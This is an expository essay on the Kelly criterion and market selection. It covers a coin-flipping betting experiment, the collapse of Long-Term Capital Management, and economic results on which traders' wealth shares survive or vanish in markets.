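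Seventeen players (28%) went bust, ending with less than $2. Thirteen others finished with at least $200, at or near the $250 cap. The remaining 31 finished with $75 on average, and the average payout across all players was $91. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, a player who always staked between 10% and 20% of their money had a 95% chance of reaching the cap. Staking only 5%, or as much as 40%, lowered that chance to about 70%.

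The 95% figure is a somewhat high benchmark because it is based on players using all the available tosses. The 61 players made 7,253 tosses, or about 119 each, partly because some went bust or reached the cap early. But even in 119 tosses, a steady stake of 20% would take roughly two thirds of players to the cap, whereas only a fifth of the actual players reached it.

The main problem was that players varied their stakes wildly, not that they consistently bet too little or too much. The average stake was 15% of the player's balance, below the Kelly fraction. But eighteen players bet everything on one toss, which gave them a 40% chance of ruin if they chose heads and a 60% chance if they chose tails, as some did. This kind of mistake doesn't show up in an average. A player who stakes 5% on nine tosses and his whole balance on heads on the tenth has an average stake of 14.5%, but a 40% chance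 of being broke after ten tosses.

Several players doubled their bets after losses, and others made small, constant bets to avoid going bust. Two thirds bet on tails at least once, and almost half did so more than five times. When asked afterwards, three quarters of those who answered said they believed what they had read about the coin, so doubt probably does not explain the bets on tails. The 13 players who bet on tails most often tended to do so just after a run of heads. Their play did not improve as the session went on.

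The sample was small, and the participants were betting only $25 of someone else's money, so a person with savings might reasonably have bet boldly. That could justify a few large bets on heads, but not bets on tails, which lose money on average whatever the bettor's attitude to risk.

### Why the best opening stake was below Kelly

The Kelly fraction would have been a good rule in this game but not the best one. *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game* works backward from the last toss to find the exact solution for a player who wants the highest expected payout. A Kelly rule adjusted for the cap earns about $240 on average, and optimal play earns $6.60 more. The best opening stake is about $2, or 8% of the balance, compared with $5 under the Kelly rule, although several other small opening stakes do almost as well.

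This is because the player has more tosses than he needs. At the Kelly stake, wealth typically grows tenfold in about 115 tosses. At half Kelly it takes about 153, which still leaves almost half the session unused. Reaching $250 early earns nothing extra, so he can accept slower growth in return for safety. The danger is a drawdown too deep to recover from in time, and smaller stakes make this much rarer.

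This result depends on both the cap and the long session. Without the cap, a player who cares only about his expected payout should bet everything on every toss. With the cap, he should stake more when the session is short. In the model with many small gains and losses, his best opening stake is about equal to the Kelly fraction when some 80 tosses remain, and larger when there are fewer. Thorp gives an extreme example in which a gambler has ten tosses to multiply his money by 1,024. He can succeed only by betting everything every time, which gives him a 0.6% chance on the 60% coin, while a Kelly gambler has no chance.

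### Long-Term Capital Management

Victor Haghani, who ran the coin experiment with Dewey, had seen a much larger collapse as a partner at Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that John Meriwether founded in 1994. Its other partners included the economists Myron Scholes and Robert Merton. The fund looked for pairs of very similar securities with slightly different prices, bought the cheaper one, sold the more expensive one short, and waited for the prices to converge.

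In theory, this kind of trade can justify enormous stakes. If two securities are equivalent, the profit is certain, and Thorp shows that the growth rate rises without limit as the stake increases. He made such a trade in 1983, when he bought $330 million of old AT&T shares and sold short $332.5 million of the shares that were about to replace them. Long-Term Capital's pairs were usually not identical, so their prices could move further apart before they converged.

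At the start of 1998 the fund had about $4.8 billion of capital and held assets worth some $125 billion, or 26 times as much. It had just returned about $2.7 billion to its investors without reducing its positions to match, raising that ratio from about 17. In August Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and investors rushed into the safest and most easily traded securities. Price gaps that the fund expected to close widened instead. By the end of the month it had lost about half its capital. Its assets had hardly shrunk, so they were now worth more than 50 times its capital, and a further 2% fall in their value would have wiped out the fund unless its short positions offset the loss.

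The Kelly rule would have required the fund to sell as it lost money, to keep its stake in proportion to its wealth. Selling was hard because its positions were so large that sales would have pushed prices further against it. Even a modest borrower can struggle to reduce his stake in time during a crash. Thorp calculates that an investor who holds shares worth twice his wealth would, after a one-day fall of 23%, hold shares worth 2.85 times his remaining wealth before he could sell anything.

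It is harder to say whether the fund bet more than the Kelly criterion recommends, because nobody knows the true odds of its trades. A leverage ratio of 26 is not reckless in itself for bets on small price gaps. Suppose, for illustration, that a set of such trades earns 1% a year more than the cost of borrowing, with a standard deviation of 1%. The Kelly fraction is then 100 times the investor's wealth, and a position of 26 times wealth would be cautious. If the standard deviation is really 3%, the Kelly fraction is only 11 times wealth, and the same position is more than double that. An investor who had measured the risk in calm years could move from the first case to the second without changing his positions.

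On 23 September 1998, at a meeting convened by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put about $3.6 billion into the fund in return for 90% of it. The previous owners kept a tenth, worth about $400 million. So the fund never reached zero, but it had too little capital left to continue without the rescue. The rescuers later closed out its positions at a modest profit, most of which went to them rather than to the people who had made the trades.

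## Which betting rule ends up with the market's wealth

The gamblers so far have faced fixed odds, but in a market the odds depend on how people bet. Suppose that before each toss of the 60% coin, everyone puts money on heads or tails, and the winners divide the whole pot in proportion to their stakes. If three quarters of the money is on heads, a claim that pays $1 on heads costs 75 cents, and one that pays $1 on tails costs 25 cents. Economists call such claims Arrow securities. People who overrate heads make tails cheap, and anyone who knows the coin better can profit from that.

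Each bettor now holds a share of the market's total wealth. A bettor vanishes if his share goes to zero, survives if it does not, and dominates if it goes to one. A bettor can vanish even while getting richer, as a half-Kelly gambler does beside a Kelly gambler at fixed odds, although his wealth grows without limit. These terms describe outcomes, whether or not a bettor cares about being richer than the others.

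### How wealth shares change

Assume that everyone spends the same portion of his wealth each round and bets the rest, so that spending leaves the shares unchanged. Let r be a bettor's share of total wealth, b the part of his stake that he puts on heads, and q the part of the whole pot that is on heads. Then q is the average of everyone's b, weighted by wealth, and it is also the price of heads. After the toss, the bettor's share is

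r × b/q if the coin lands heads, and r × (1 − b)/(1 − q) if it lands tails.

A bettor gains on heads if he bet a larger share of his money on heads than the share of the whole pot that was bet there. Biologists and game theorists describe this kind of growth with the replicator dynamics, an equation in which a type spreads at a rate set by its success relative to the average. Norman derives the replicator dynamics for shares of consumption in an economy where people have logarithmic utility.

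To compare two bettors, divide one share by the other. The price cancels. Heads multiplies the ratio r₁/r₂ by b₁/b₂, and tails multiplies it by (1 − b₁)/(1 − b₂). If p is the true chance of heads, the logarithm of the ratio changes each round by an average of

p ln(b₁/b₂) + (1 − p) ln((1 − b₁)/(1 − b₂)) = D(p, b₂) − D(p, b₁),

where D is the relative entropy, as in the formula for a single gambler at fixed odds. Here D(p, b) = p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b)), which is zero if a bettor splits his money exactly as the coin does, and positive otherwise. Over many independent rounds the average settles at this value with probability one, so the bettor with the smaller relative entropy takes an ever larger share of what the two own.

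Take one bettor who splits his money 60/40 between heads and tails and another who splits it 90/10. Heads cuts the first bettor's lead by a third, while tails quadruples it. The average change in its logarithm is

0.6 × ln(2/3) + 0.4 × ln 4 ≈ 0.31.

If the two bettors start with equal wealth and ten rounds bring six heads and four tails, the most likely split, the first ends up (2/3)⁶ × 4⁴, or about 22, times as rich as the second. The first bettor loses ground in most rounds, and he still has a 17% chance of being behind after ten. After a hundred rounds, that chance is about one in 9,000.

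| Split between heads and tails | Relative entropy from the 60% coin | Typical lead of a 60/40 bettor after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.020 | 7.5 times |
| 70/30 | 0.023 | 9.6 times |
| 80/20 | 0.105 | 35,000 times |
| 90/10 | 0.311 | 33 trillion times |
| 100/0 | infinite | the other is broke |

As a bettor's share of the wealth grows, the price of heads moves toward the fraction that bettor puts on heads. When the 60/40 and 90/10 bettors start with equal wealth, heads costs 75 cents. After ten typical rounds, the 60/40 bettor has 96% of the wealth and heads costs 61 cents.

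If nobody splits his money correctly, the bettor whose split has the smallest relative entropy to the true probabilities still dominates, and the price settles at his mistaken estimate. Blume and Easley point out that selection cannot make the market better informed than its best-informed trader. In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Kets, Pennock and colleagues work through a case with two Kelly bettors, one who thinks an event has a 30% chance and one who thinks 80%. The second ends up with all the money if the true chance is above 56.1%, and the first does if it is below. If the true chance is 57%, the price of a contract that pays $1 ends up at 80 cents.

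### Wealth shares and Bayes' rule

Splitting all one's money between the outcomes in proportion to one's beliefs is equivalent to staking the Kelly fraction and keeping the rest in cash. If a claim that pays $1 costs 75 cents for heads and 25 cents for tails, a bettor with $100 who gives heads a 60% chance spends $60 on 80 heads claims and $40 on 160 tails claims. Eighty pairs of claims pay $80 whatever happens, so he is in effect keeping $80 and staking $20 on tails. The Kelly formula also gives 20% for a bet that wins 40% of the time and pays three to one.

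The equation for shares is also Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a hypothesis by multiplying it by the chance the hypothesis gave to what actually happened, then dividing by the overall chance of that outcome. Replacing "probability of the hypothesis" with "wealth share" gives r × b/q. Suppose a statistician starts out thinking a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 60% of the time or one that lands heads 90% of the time. After seeing six heads and four tails, the statistician would give the 60% coin a probability of 96%, which is also the share of wealth the 60/40 bettor holds after the same ten tosses.

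In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) simulated a market of a hundred Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth and with beliefs about an event's probability drawn at random between 0 and 1. In one run the event occurred in ten of the first fifteen rounds, and the richest bettors were then those who put its probability near two thirds. The whole distribution of wealth matched the one that Bayes' rule gives for someone who starts out treating every probability as equally likely and sees those fifteen results. The market price changed because money moved from less accurate bettors to more accurate ones, while each bettor's belief stayed the same.

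They also prove a guarantee that needs no assumption about how the events come about. A forecaster's score is the sum of ln(1/q) over all rounds, where q is the probability he gave to what then happened, so a lower score is better. The market price's score exceeds any given bettor's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the share of wealth with which that bettor started. This is because his share at any time is w multiplied by e raised to the market's score minus his, and no share can exceed 1. So if one bettor is far better than the rest and starts with 1% of the money, the market's total score is worse than his by at most about 4.6, however many rounds are played.

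### Informed traders who lose everything

In 1992 Blume and Easley modeled a market in which traders follow any rule they like for saving and for dividing their savings among Arrow securities, and prices adjust until demand equals supply. If one trader's rule gives his wealth share the highest expected growth rate whatever the others do, he ends up with all the wealth, and prices become what they would be if he were alone in the market. Among traders who save the same portion of their wealth, the winning rule is to divide savings in proportion to the true probabilities, as a trader with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs does.

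Traders with correct beliefs can still lose their share of the market's wealth if they use the wrong betting rule. Bottazzi and Dindo (2014), in *Evolution and market behavior with endogenous investment rules*, note that Blume and Easley constructed examples in which the best-informed trader's share of wealth shrinks toward zero.

With the 60% coin, a bettor who knows the true odds can lose market share to one who doesn't. Suppose nearly all the money belongs to a bettor who splits it 70/30 between heads and tails, so a ticket paying $1 on heads costs about 70 cents. A newcomer knows the true chance of heads is 60%, so he sees that tails are underpriced. His relative risk aversion is only a quarter, which makes him bolder than Samuelson's Tom. To maximize the expected utility of his wealth after the round, he puts about $72 of every $100 on tails and $28 on heads. His expected wealth rises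 by 20% a round, but while he is small his share of the market's wealth typically shrinks by 17% a round, because 28/72 is much further from the true 60/40 than 70/30 is (the relative entropies are 0.214 and 0.023). In effect he stakes 59% of his wealth on tails, where the Kelly fraction is 14%.

The same newcomer would win if he had started out rich. If he held nearly all the money, the price would be close to 60 cents, he would split his money about 60/40, and the 70/30 bettor's share of the wealth would slowly shrink toward zero. Which rule is better depends on the price, so the eventual winner depends on who starts out rich and on early luck. Bottazzi and Dindo find that this dependence is common when rules respond to prices. Sometimes either of two rules can prevail, and sometimes neither can and prices never settle. They also construct a price-dependent version of Kelly's rule that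 destabilizes any lasting mispricing and that no competing rule can drive out.

A risk-neutral trader does even worse. With heads at 70 cents, a dollar on heads returns 86 cents on average and a dollar on tails returns $1.33, so he puts everything on tails and has a 60% chance of being broke after one toss. If heads are too cheap, he puts everything on heads, like the all-in gambler. Bottazzi and Dindo note that in a market for Arrow securities, any trader whose rule leaves out one of the assets will almost surely lose everything within a finite time. With the 60% coin this happens quickly, but a trader who leaves out only a rare outcome would last longer and might seem skilled until it occurred.

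J. Bradford DeLong and three colleagues argued in 1991, however, that irrationally overconfident traders can come to dominate a market because they take more risk and earn higher expected returns. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, raise two objections. First, expected returns do not determine who survives, as the newcomer's 20% shows. Second, prices in the 1991 model are set outside it, so its traders do not really trade with each other. If overconfident traders came to own most of a real market, prices would reflect their beliefs, and better-informed traders might be able to take advantage of them. The second objection seems to me more important for an argument about competition, because a strategy that does well at given prices may change those prices as it gains wealth.

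### What happens to cautious traders

An informed trader who is too cautious is much safer. If the newcomer's relative risk aversion is 2 instead of a quarter, and heads costs 70 cents, he puts about $65 of every $100 on heads and $35 on tails. His split is closer to 60/40 than the 70/30 bettor's, so his share grows by 1.7% a round, against 2.3% for a Kelly bettor in his place.

A trader who bets fractional Kelly also survives against any rivals in this market if his belief is correct. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fixed part of the Kelly fraction is the same as betting full Kelly on a belief between one's own and the market price. Half Kelly, for example, puts the belief halfway. The trader's split b therefore lies between the truth p and the price q. The average change in the logarithm of his share is D(p, q) − D(p, b), which is never negative because b is never further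 from p than q is. The logarithm also cannot rise above zero, because his share cannot exceed one. A quantity with an upper limit whose average change is never negative does not fall to minus infinity, so his share does not shrink to zero.

At fixed odds, a half-Kelly gambler keeps falling further behind a Kelly gambler forever. In a market where both know the true probability, he falls behind only while mistaken bettors still have money to lose. Once they have lost it, the price equals the true probability, so neither informed trader has a reason to bet and their shares of the wealth stop changing.

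Traders with wrong beliefs can also survive if they bet cautiously. Kets and colleagues simulated markets in which one bettor put the chance of an event at 30% and another put it at 80%, when the true chance was 60%. They ran each market for 100,000 rounds and repeated it 1,000 times. When both bettors staked the full Kelly fraction, only the second survived, and the price went to 80 cents. When both staked 1% of that fraction, both survived, and the average price was 60 cents, matching the true chance. Kets and colleagues conjecture, with support from their simulations but no proof, that with stakes this small the bettors' average shares of wealth approach 40% and 60%.

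This is because a cautious bettor gives weight to the price. When the 80% bettor owns nearly everything, a half-Kelly bettor who believes in 30% bets as if he believed in 55%, which is much closer to the truth than 80%, so he starts to win money back. The same calculation suggests that he vanishes only if both bettors stake more than about 85% of the Kelly fraction. Professional gamblers who stake half Kelly therefore weaken the process that is supposed to remove the less accurate among them, and this makes the price more accurate.

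### Investing in proportion to expected dividends

Unlike a ticket that pays only on heads, most assets pay something in many circumstances. Igor Evstigneev, Thorsten Hens, Klaus Reiner Schenk-Hoppé, Rabah Amir and others have developed evolutionary finance, which studies how investment rules compete in markets for such assets. It makes no assumption about what investors want or believe, and considers only how they divide their money.

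After each round, an investor's share of total wealth is the sum, over all assets, of the fraction of the asset he owns times that asset's share of all dividends paid in the round. The winning rule divides money among the assets in proportion to their average shares of dividends, whatever the assets cost. Suppose it rains in 40% of rounds and the only two assets are an umbrella maker and an ice cream maker. The umbrella maker pays 70% of all dividends when it rains and 20% when it is dry. Its average share is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%, so the rule puts 40% of the investor's money into umbrellas and 60% into ice cream. When the two assets are tickets on heads and tails, the rule gives the Kelly bettor's 60/40 split.

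The rule is hard to displace because, when nearly all the money follows it, each asset's price is proportional to its expected dividend. Every portfolio then has the same expected return, so taking more risk earns nothing extra on average. If an investor divides his money equally, his share of the market's wealth rises by 12.5% when it rains and falls by 8.3% when it is dry. His expected share stays the same, but the losses are more frequent, and his typical share shrinks by about 0.5% a round. If nearly all the money is split equally instead, an investor who follows the 40/60 rule typically increases his share by about 3.5% a round.

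Amir, Evstigneev and colleagues (2002), in *Market Selection and Survival of Investment Strategies*, prove that the rule can take the whole market even when investors revise their portfolios in response to events. Their assumptions are fairly strict:

- Assets last one round and then reappear in the same quantities.
- Investors reinvest everything they earn and cannot sell what they do not own.
- The chances for the next round depend only on the present state of the world.
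- No asset merely duplicates a combination of others, and every asset has a positive expected payoff.
- Each investor always keeps at least some minimum part of his money in every asset.

The one exception to the rule's dominance is an investor who holds the market portfolio, meaning the same fraction of every asset. He earns the average return in every round, so his share of the market's wealth neither shrinks nor grows, and he can survive without knowing anything about dividends. Amir and colleagues show that the winning rule takes over at an exponential rate if and only if it stays clearly different from the market portfolio in a lasting fraction of rounds.

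In *Globally Evolutionarily Stable Portfolio Rules*, Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé extend the theory to long-lived assets, such as company shares, where investors consume part of their dividends and reinvest the rest. They find that, for investors who keep fixed proportions in each asset, a single rule, again related to Kelly's, gains a positive share of wealth from any starting point.

Recent work focuses on what an investor can guarantee against rivals who may do anything, including copying him or reacting to his trades. Chen (2024), in *Evolutionary Finance*, reviews the results for assets that last one round. Survival here means that an investor's share of wealth stays above some positive level with probability one. The expected-dividend rule survives against any combination of rivals, and the proof uses the same upward drift in the logarithm of the share that protects the cautious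 bettor. Variants of the rule also survive in markets with cash and in markets where rivals can sell short.

Among rules that depend only on the history of events, and not on what other investors have done, this one is essentially unique. Any other such rule that always survives must converge to it fast enough that the squared differences between the two have a finite sum. A rule that always differs from it by a fixed amount, whether too aggressive or too cautious, will lose everything to some rival. Rules that respond to rivals can survive without converging to it. In Chen's counterexample, two assets pay out with probabilities of one third and two thirds. An investor puts 25% of his money into the first asset as long as his rival has never put in more than that, and otherwise switches to one third for good. He always survives, even if he stays at 25% forever, because in that case his rival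 is at least as far from one third as he is. Chen (2025), in *Evolutionary Finance*, a companion survey of long-lived assets, reports that a rule of the same type survives there too and is unique in the same sense.

These rules, known as survival investment strategies, are not quite the same as the growth-maximizing strategies of Kelly and Breiman. *Survival investment strategies in a continuous-time market model with competition* (2018) explains that survival strategies cannot be found by maximizing one investor's growth, because growth depends on prices, and prices depend on what unknown rivals will do. Remarkably, there is still a good rule that does not depend on the rivals' strategies.

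The guarantee depends on knowing the expected dividends and on not borrowing. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (2020) describes a simulated market with a Kelly bettor who has to estimate them from past data and can borrow to invest more than he owns. After a long rise in prices, his estimates lead him to take a large position with borrowed money. If prices then drop faster than he revises his estimates, he keeps that position as it loses value and can go bankrupt.

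## When agents also choose how much to save

So far, everyone in these markets has spent the same portion of his wealth each round. If bettors spend different portions, one who saves more can outgrow one who bets better. Suppose one bettor splits his bets 60/40 between heads and tails, matching the 60% coin, and saves 95% of his wealth each round. Another splits his bets 70/30 and saves 98%. The second bettor's worse split lowers the logarithm of his wealth relative to the first bettor's by 0.023 a round on average, but his higher saving raises it by ln(0.98/0.95) = 0.031. His relative wealth therefore typically grows by about 0.9% a round, or 70-fold in 500 rounds. The price of heads moves toward 70 cents, even though the first bettor knows the probability is 60%.

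Saving more can make up only for modest betting mistakes. Splitting bets 90/10 lowers log growth by 0.311 a round, so a bettor who does this and spends nothing still falls behind an accurate rival who saves more than 73% of their wealth each round.

### What decides who keeps consuming

These saving rates were arbitrary. To see which ones people would choose, suppose that traders live forever and that each has a discount factor β, the weight he gives to utility one round later relative to utility now. A trader with β = 0.95 and logarithmic utility saves exactly 95% of his wealth each round. Suppose also that markets are complete, so that before the first toss a trader can buy a claim to a unit of consumption after any particular sequence of heads and tails.

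Let h be a sequence of t tosses, q(h) the price of that claim, b(h) the probability the trader gives to the sequence, and c the amount he plans to consume if it happens. One more unit after h adds β^t × b(h) × u′(c) to his expected utility. Here u′(c) is his marginal utility, the benefit of a little more consumption to someone who already consumes c. If a dollar bought more utility after one sequence than after another, he would move money to the first. In his best plan, the gain per dollar is therefore the same number k for every sequence:

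β^t b(h) u′(c) = k q(h).

All traders face the same prices, so dividing one trader's equation by another's removes them:

u₁′(c₁)/u₂′(c₂) = (k₁/k₂) × (β₂/β₁)^t × b₂(h)/b₁(h).

Over many independent tosses, the logarithm of this ratio changes each round by an average of

[ln β₂ − D(p, b₂)] − [ln β₁ − D(p, b₁)],

where p is the true chance of heads, b₁ and b₂ are what the traders believe it to be, and D is the relative entropy, as before. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, call ln β − D(p, b) a trader's survival index. If trader 1 has the higher index, his marginal utility becomes negligible compared with trader 2's.

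If total resources stay between two fixed positive amounts, trader 1 can never consume more than the upper amount, so his marginal utility cannot fall to zero. The ratio can then go to zero only if trader 2's marginal utility grows without limit, which means that his consumption goes to zero. Trader 2 therefore vanishes whatever the two utility functions are, as long as marginal utility rises without limit when consumption approaches zero.

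As Blume and Easley recount, Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that if traders are equally patient and at least one has correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs survive. His model was an economy where people trade shares in productive assets. In another 2006 paper, Blume and Easley extended the result to every economy with complete markets and bounded resources. If discount factors differ, the trader with the highest index may have a mistaken belief, and prices then converge to it, as they did with the 70/30 bettor.

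Traders can also vanish because they learn slowly. Suppose equally patient traders all use Bayes' rule and eventually learn the truth, but some began by considering more complicated theories and so have more quantities to estimate. Those with more to estimate learn more slowly, and that alone is enough to make them vanish.

### Bold traders who save more

Risk aversion does not matter here, even though the informed newcomer with a relative risk aversion of a quarter lost ground to the 70/30 bettor who owned nearly everything. The newcomer lost ground only because he saved the same portion as everyone else.

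If both of them choose their savings with a discount factor of 0.7, the 70/30 bettor, who has logarithmic utility, saves 70% of his wealth. The newcomer finds the odds on tails so attractive that he saves 93%. With this extra saving, his share typically grows by 9% a round, and he eventually owns almost everything, however little he started with. *Survival in speculative markets* (Dindo, 2019) describes such behaviour by an effective belief, which reflects how a trader divides his money between outcomes, and an effective discount factor, which reflects his choices over time. The newcomer makes a bad mistake by betting as if heads had a 28% chance, but he more than makes up for it by saving as if his discount factor were 0.93.

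Risk aversion still affects the speed of selection. While a trader is small, the typical growth or decline of his consumption is inversely proportional to his relative risk aversion. An equally patient trader who believes in a 90% coin typically loses 27% of his consumption a round to accurate rivals if his utility is logarithmic, 46% if his relative risk aversion is a half, and 14% if it is 2. With lower risk aversion, accurate traders therefore win sooner and mistaken traders are eliminated sooner.

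The result does not cover a risk-neutral trader, whose marginal utility is the same at every level of consumption, including zero, and who still bets everything on one outcome. It also does not cover an agent that bets like the newcomer but spends like its neighbours.

Too much caution can also drive a trader out of the market. In 2008 Scott Condie studied traders who consider a set of probabilities possible and judge each portfolio by the worst of them. As Blume and Easley report, these traders can survive if total resources are constant, but they have no lasting effect on prices. If total resources fluctuate, someone has to bear that risk and is rewarded for it. A trader who refuses it falls behind, and one who accepts some of it behaves like a pessimist with wrong beliefs. Either way, he vanishes if his set of probabilities has the truth in its interior and he faces ordinary traders with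 correct beliefs.

When two traders tie for the highest index, neither vanishes. On the 60% coin, a trader who thinks the chance of heads is 70% ties with one who thinks it is 49.4%. Each will at times own nearly everything, so the price of heads keeps wandering between about 49 and 70 cents. *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari, 2017) shows that a third trader who copies whoever has gained the most vanishes, even if trading costs nothing. The copier switches only after a new leader has overtaken the old one, so at each change he has been following the wrong trader for a while, and the losses add up.

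### Growing economies

Blume and Easley warned that their conclusion may fail if total resources grow too quickly. Suppose two traders have the same beliefs and the same patience, but the first has a relative risk aversion of 0.5 and the second a relative risk aversion of 1. Their marginal utilities are 1/√c₁ and 1/c₂. Since the traders agree about everything else, the ratio of the two stays constant, which gives

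c₂ = constant × √c₁.

The second trader's consumption grows only as the square root of the first's. If both start by consuming one unit, the second consumes 10 when the first consumes 100, and 100 when the first consumes 10,000. If total consumption grows 2% a year, the second trader's share falls from a half to 9% after about 200 years and to 1% after about 430. He vanishes in the sense used here, even though he keeps getting richer.

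Nothing in this example is uncertain, so the first trader does not win by taking risks. Blume and Easley call it misleading to read the number as risk aversion here. In the usual utility functions, the same number also measures how much a person minds uneven consumption over time. If the interest rate is one percentage point above the rate at which both traders discount the future, the second plans for his consumption to grow by 1% a year and the first by 2%. The first trader is more willing to wait, which is enough to win in a growing economy. In a shrinking economy, the second trader has the advantage.

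Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, combines patience, accuracy of belief and relative risk aversion in one survival index, on which the lowest value wins. The equations above lead to an index of the same kind for an economy with steady growth:

index = impatience + relative risk aversion × growth rate + D(truth, belief),

where impatience is the yearly rate at which a trader discounts the future. Without uncertainty, the index is the interest rate at which a trader would be content to let his consumption grow in step with the economy. The trader with the lowest index accepts an interest rate at which everyone else would rather spend.

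For an investor who misjudges the economy's growth, the last term is half the square of the ratio of his error to the volatility of growth. Suppose the economy typically grows by 2% a year with a volatility of 3%, and everyone discounts the future at 2% a year.

| Investor | Impatience | Risk aversion × growth | Cost of wrong belief | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, relative risk aversion 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0 | 4.0% |
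| Accurate, relative risk aversion 2 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 0 | 6.0% |
| Thinks growth is half a point higher, relative risk aversion 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 5.4% |
| Thinks growth is half a point higher, relative risk aversion 0.25 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3.9% |

The last investor in the table dominates although his beliefs are wrong. Yan's paper also concludes that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with persistently and substantially wrong beliefs take over, but it finds that selection is extremely slow. If only the first and third investors were in the market, the wrong one's consumption relative to the other's would typically halve every 50 years. The last investor would need more than 600 years to halve the first one's share. Because selection is so slow, it gives little reason to expect any particular kind of agent to dominate at any given time.

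### Overconfidence at fixed prices

In the cases so far, a trader with mistaken beliefs wins because he saves enough to make up for his errors. The overconfident traders that J. Bradford DeLong, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann described in 1991 gain from the error itself. Each asset in their model is exposed to a shock common to all assets and a shock of its own. These traders underestimate the asset-specific risk, so they hold more of the assets than accurate traders do.

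Holding more shares raises overconfident investors' expected return, and it can raise their growth rate too. In the earlier example, shares beat cash by 5% a year with a standard deviation of 20%, and the Kelly fraction is 125% of wealth. An investor with a relative risk aversion of 3 who estimates the variance correctly holds 42% of his wealth in shares, and his wealth grows 1.7% a year faster than cash. If he thinks the variance is half what it is, he holds 83% and his wealth grows 2.8% a year faster than cash. The same mistake would make an investor with logarithmic utility hold twice the Kelly fraction and lose all his growth over cash. At this degree of overconfidence, the error raises growth only for investors with a relative risk aversion above 1.5, because it moves them closer to the Kelly fraction.

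The calculation takes the 5% as given, as the 1991 model does, although the reward would shrink if such investors bid up the price.

DeLong and his colleagues also argued that overconfident traders can do well as a group even if almost all of them fail, because a few become very rich. Blume and Easley reply with an example in which each trader bets on his own coin. Suppose each coin lands heads 60% of the time and bets pay even odds. A thousand traders put 60% of their money on heads and 40% on tails, another thousand put 90% on heads and 10% on tails, and everyone starts with $1 and reinvests all of it. After 100 rounds the first group owns about $50,000. The second group's expected total is $2.8 billion, but in roughly three cases out of four it owns less than $1,000. The expected total would be a good guide if there were infinitely many traders, but with any finite number, the second group's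 share of the two groups' wealth goes to zero if the betting goes on long enough.

### When the rich become more cautious

Traders with less accurate beliefs can also survive because more accurate traders care less about further gains as they grow richer. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) studies two traders with the same utility function, one of whom is persistently less accurate. The less accurate trader vanishes if total resources are bounded, or if relative risk aversion is bounded, meaning that it never exceeds some fixed number however rich a trader becomes.

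If neither condition holds, the outcome depends on whether risk aversion rises faster than the traders' beliefs drift apart. In one example, once a trader's consumption passes a certain level, he dislikes a gamble over a given number of dollars equally however rich he is, so his relative risk aversion rises in proportion to his consumption. His marginal utility is then proportional to e^(−c), and the first-order conditions determine the difference between the two traders' consumption instead of the ratio. With the values that Kogan and colleagues plot, that difference typically grows by 0.125 units a year, while the economy grows by almost 2% a year. If the economy starts at one unit, after 400 years the accurate trader consumes 50 units more than the other, out of a total of about 1,800. The less accurate trader still consumes 49% of the total, and his share approaches a half.

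Both of these traders are bounded agents, and a bounded agent fares much worse against an expansionist one. If one of them had logarithmic utility instead, and the two were equally accurate and patient, the bounded trader's consumption would grow only as the logarithm of the other's, so he would consume about 7 units when the other consumed 1,800. He would not be ruined, and he would want little more, but his share would go to zero.

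A trader with wrong beliefs survives if relative risk aversion rises even slightly with consumption. When the economy grows steadily and relative risk aversion at consumption x is (1 + x)^α, he vanishes if α is zero or negative and survives if α is between zero and one. The usual assumption, constant relative risk aversion, is the boundary case α = 0.

Kogan and colleagues also show that a trader who vanishes can still influence prices, so the effects of reckless agents may remain even where selection removes them. In one of their examples, the share of consumption going to the trader with wrong beliefs falls to zero but keeps fluctuating. The accurate trader has become so risk averse that these tiny fluctuations in what is left for him change what he will pay for assets, which permanently alters the market's reward for bearing risk. A trader can also survive without affecting prices.

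### Separating risk from time

In the usual utility functions, a single parameter sets both risk aversion and unwillingness to shift consumption over time. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, lets the two vary separately. He finds that in a two-trader economy, the trader with less accurate beliefs can dominate or coexist with the other for broad ranges of plausible parameter values.

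An optimist might gain, for example, in an economy where everyone has a relative risk aversion of 5. Shares must then offer a high reward, or nobody would hold them. The Kelly fraction is about five times an investor's wealth, but accurate investors hold shares worth only as much as their wealth. An optimist holds more, and his wealth grows faster. He is aggressive by the standards of this economy, but he overbets only if his shares are worth more than about five times his wealth.

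With the usual utility functions, investors this averse to risk are also reluctant to postpone consumption. The optimist expects to be rich, so he spends more now, which cancels his advantage. If his preferences let him be averse to risk and still willing to postpone consumption, he keeps the advantage. In Borovička's 2011 draft, an agent with wrong beliefs survives alongside an accurate one if, as his share approaches zero, his effective discount rate falls below the accurate agent's by more than half the square of his error, with the error measured in units of volatility. For the half-point error in the table above, the required gap is again 1.4% a year.

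In that draft, optimists dominate when risk aversion is high enough. Pessimists can survive if people are very willing to shift consumption over time and risk aversion isn't too high, because pessimists who bet heavily against growth also expect high returns and save more to earn them. When risk aversion is low enough relative to people's unwillingness to shift consumption, only one agent survives and chance decides which, so an agent with accurate beliefs can lose everything to a mistaken one through early bad luck.

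### Bets that nobody can place

All these results assume complete markets, in which an accurate trader can bet against any mistake. Blume and Easley construct an example in which he cannot. Two traders can save only by buying one asset, which doubles their money each round. The first knows this, while the second is certain that it triples his money. Both have a relative risk aversion of 0.5. The first saves a quarter of his wealth each round, and the second, expecting a higher return, saves three eighths. Both earn the same return, so the ratio of the second trader's wealth to the first's grows by half each round. If they start with equal wealth, the first has less than 2% of the total after ten rounds.

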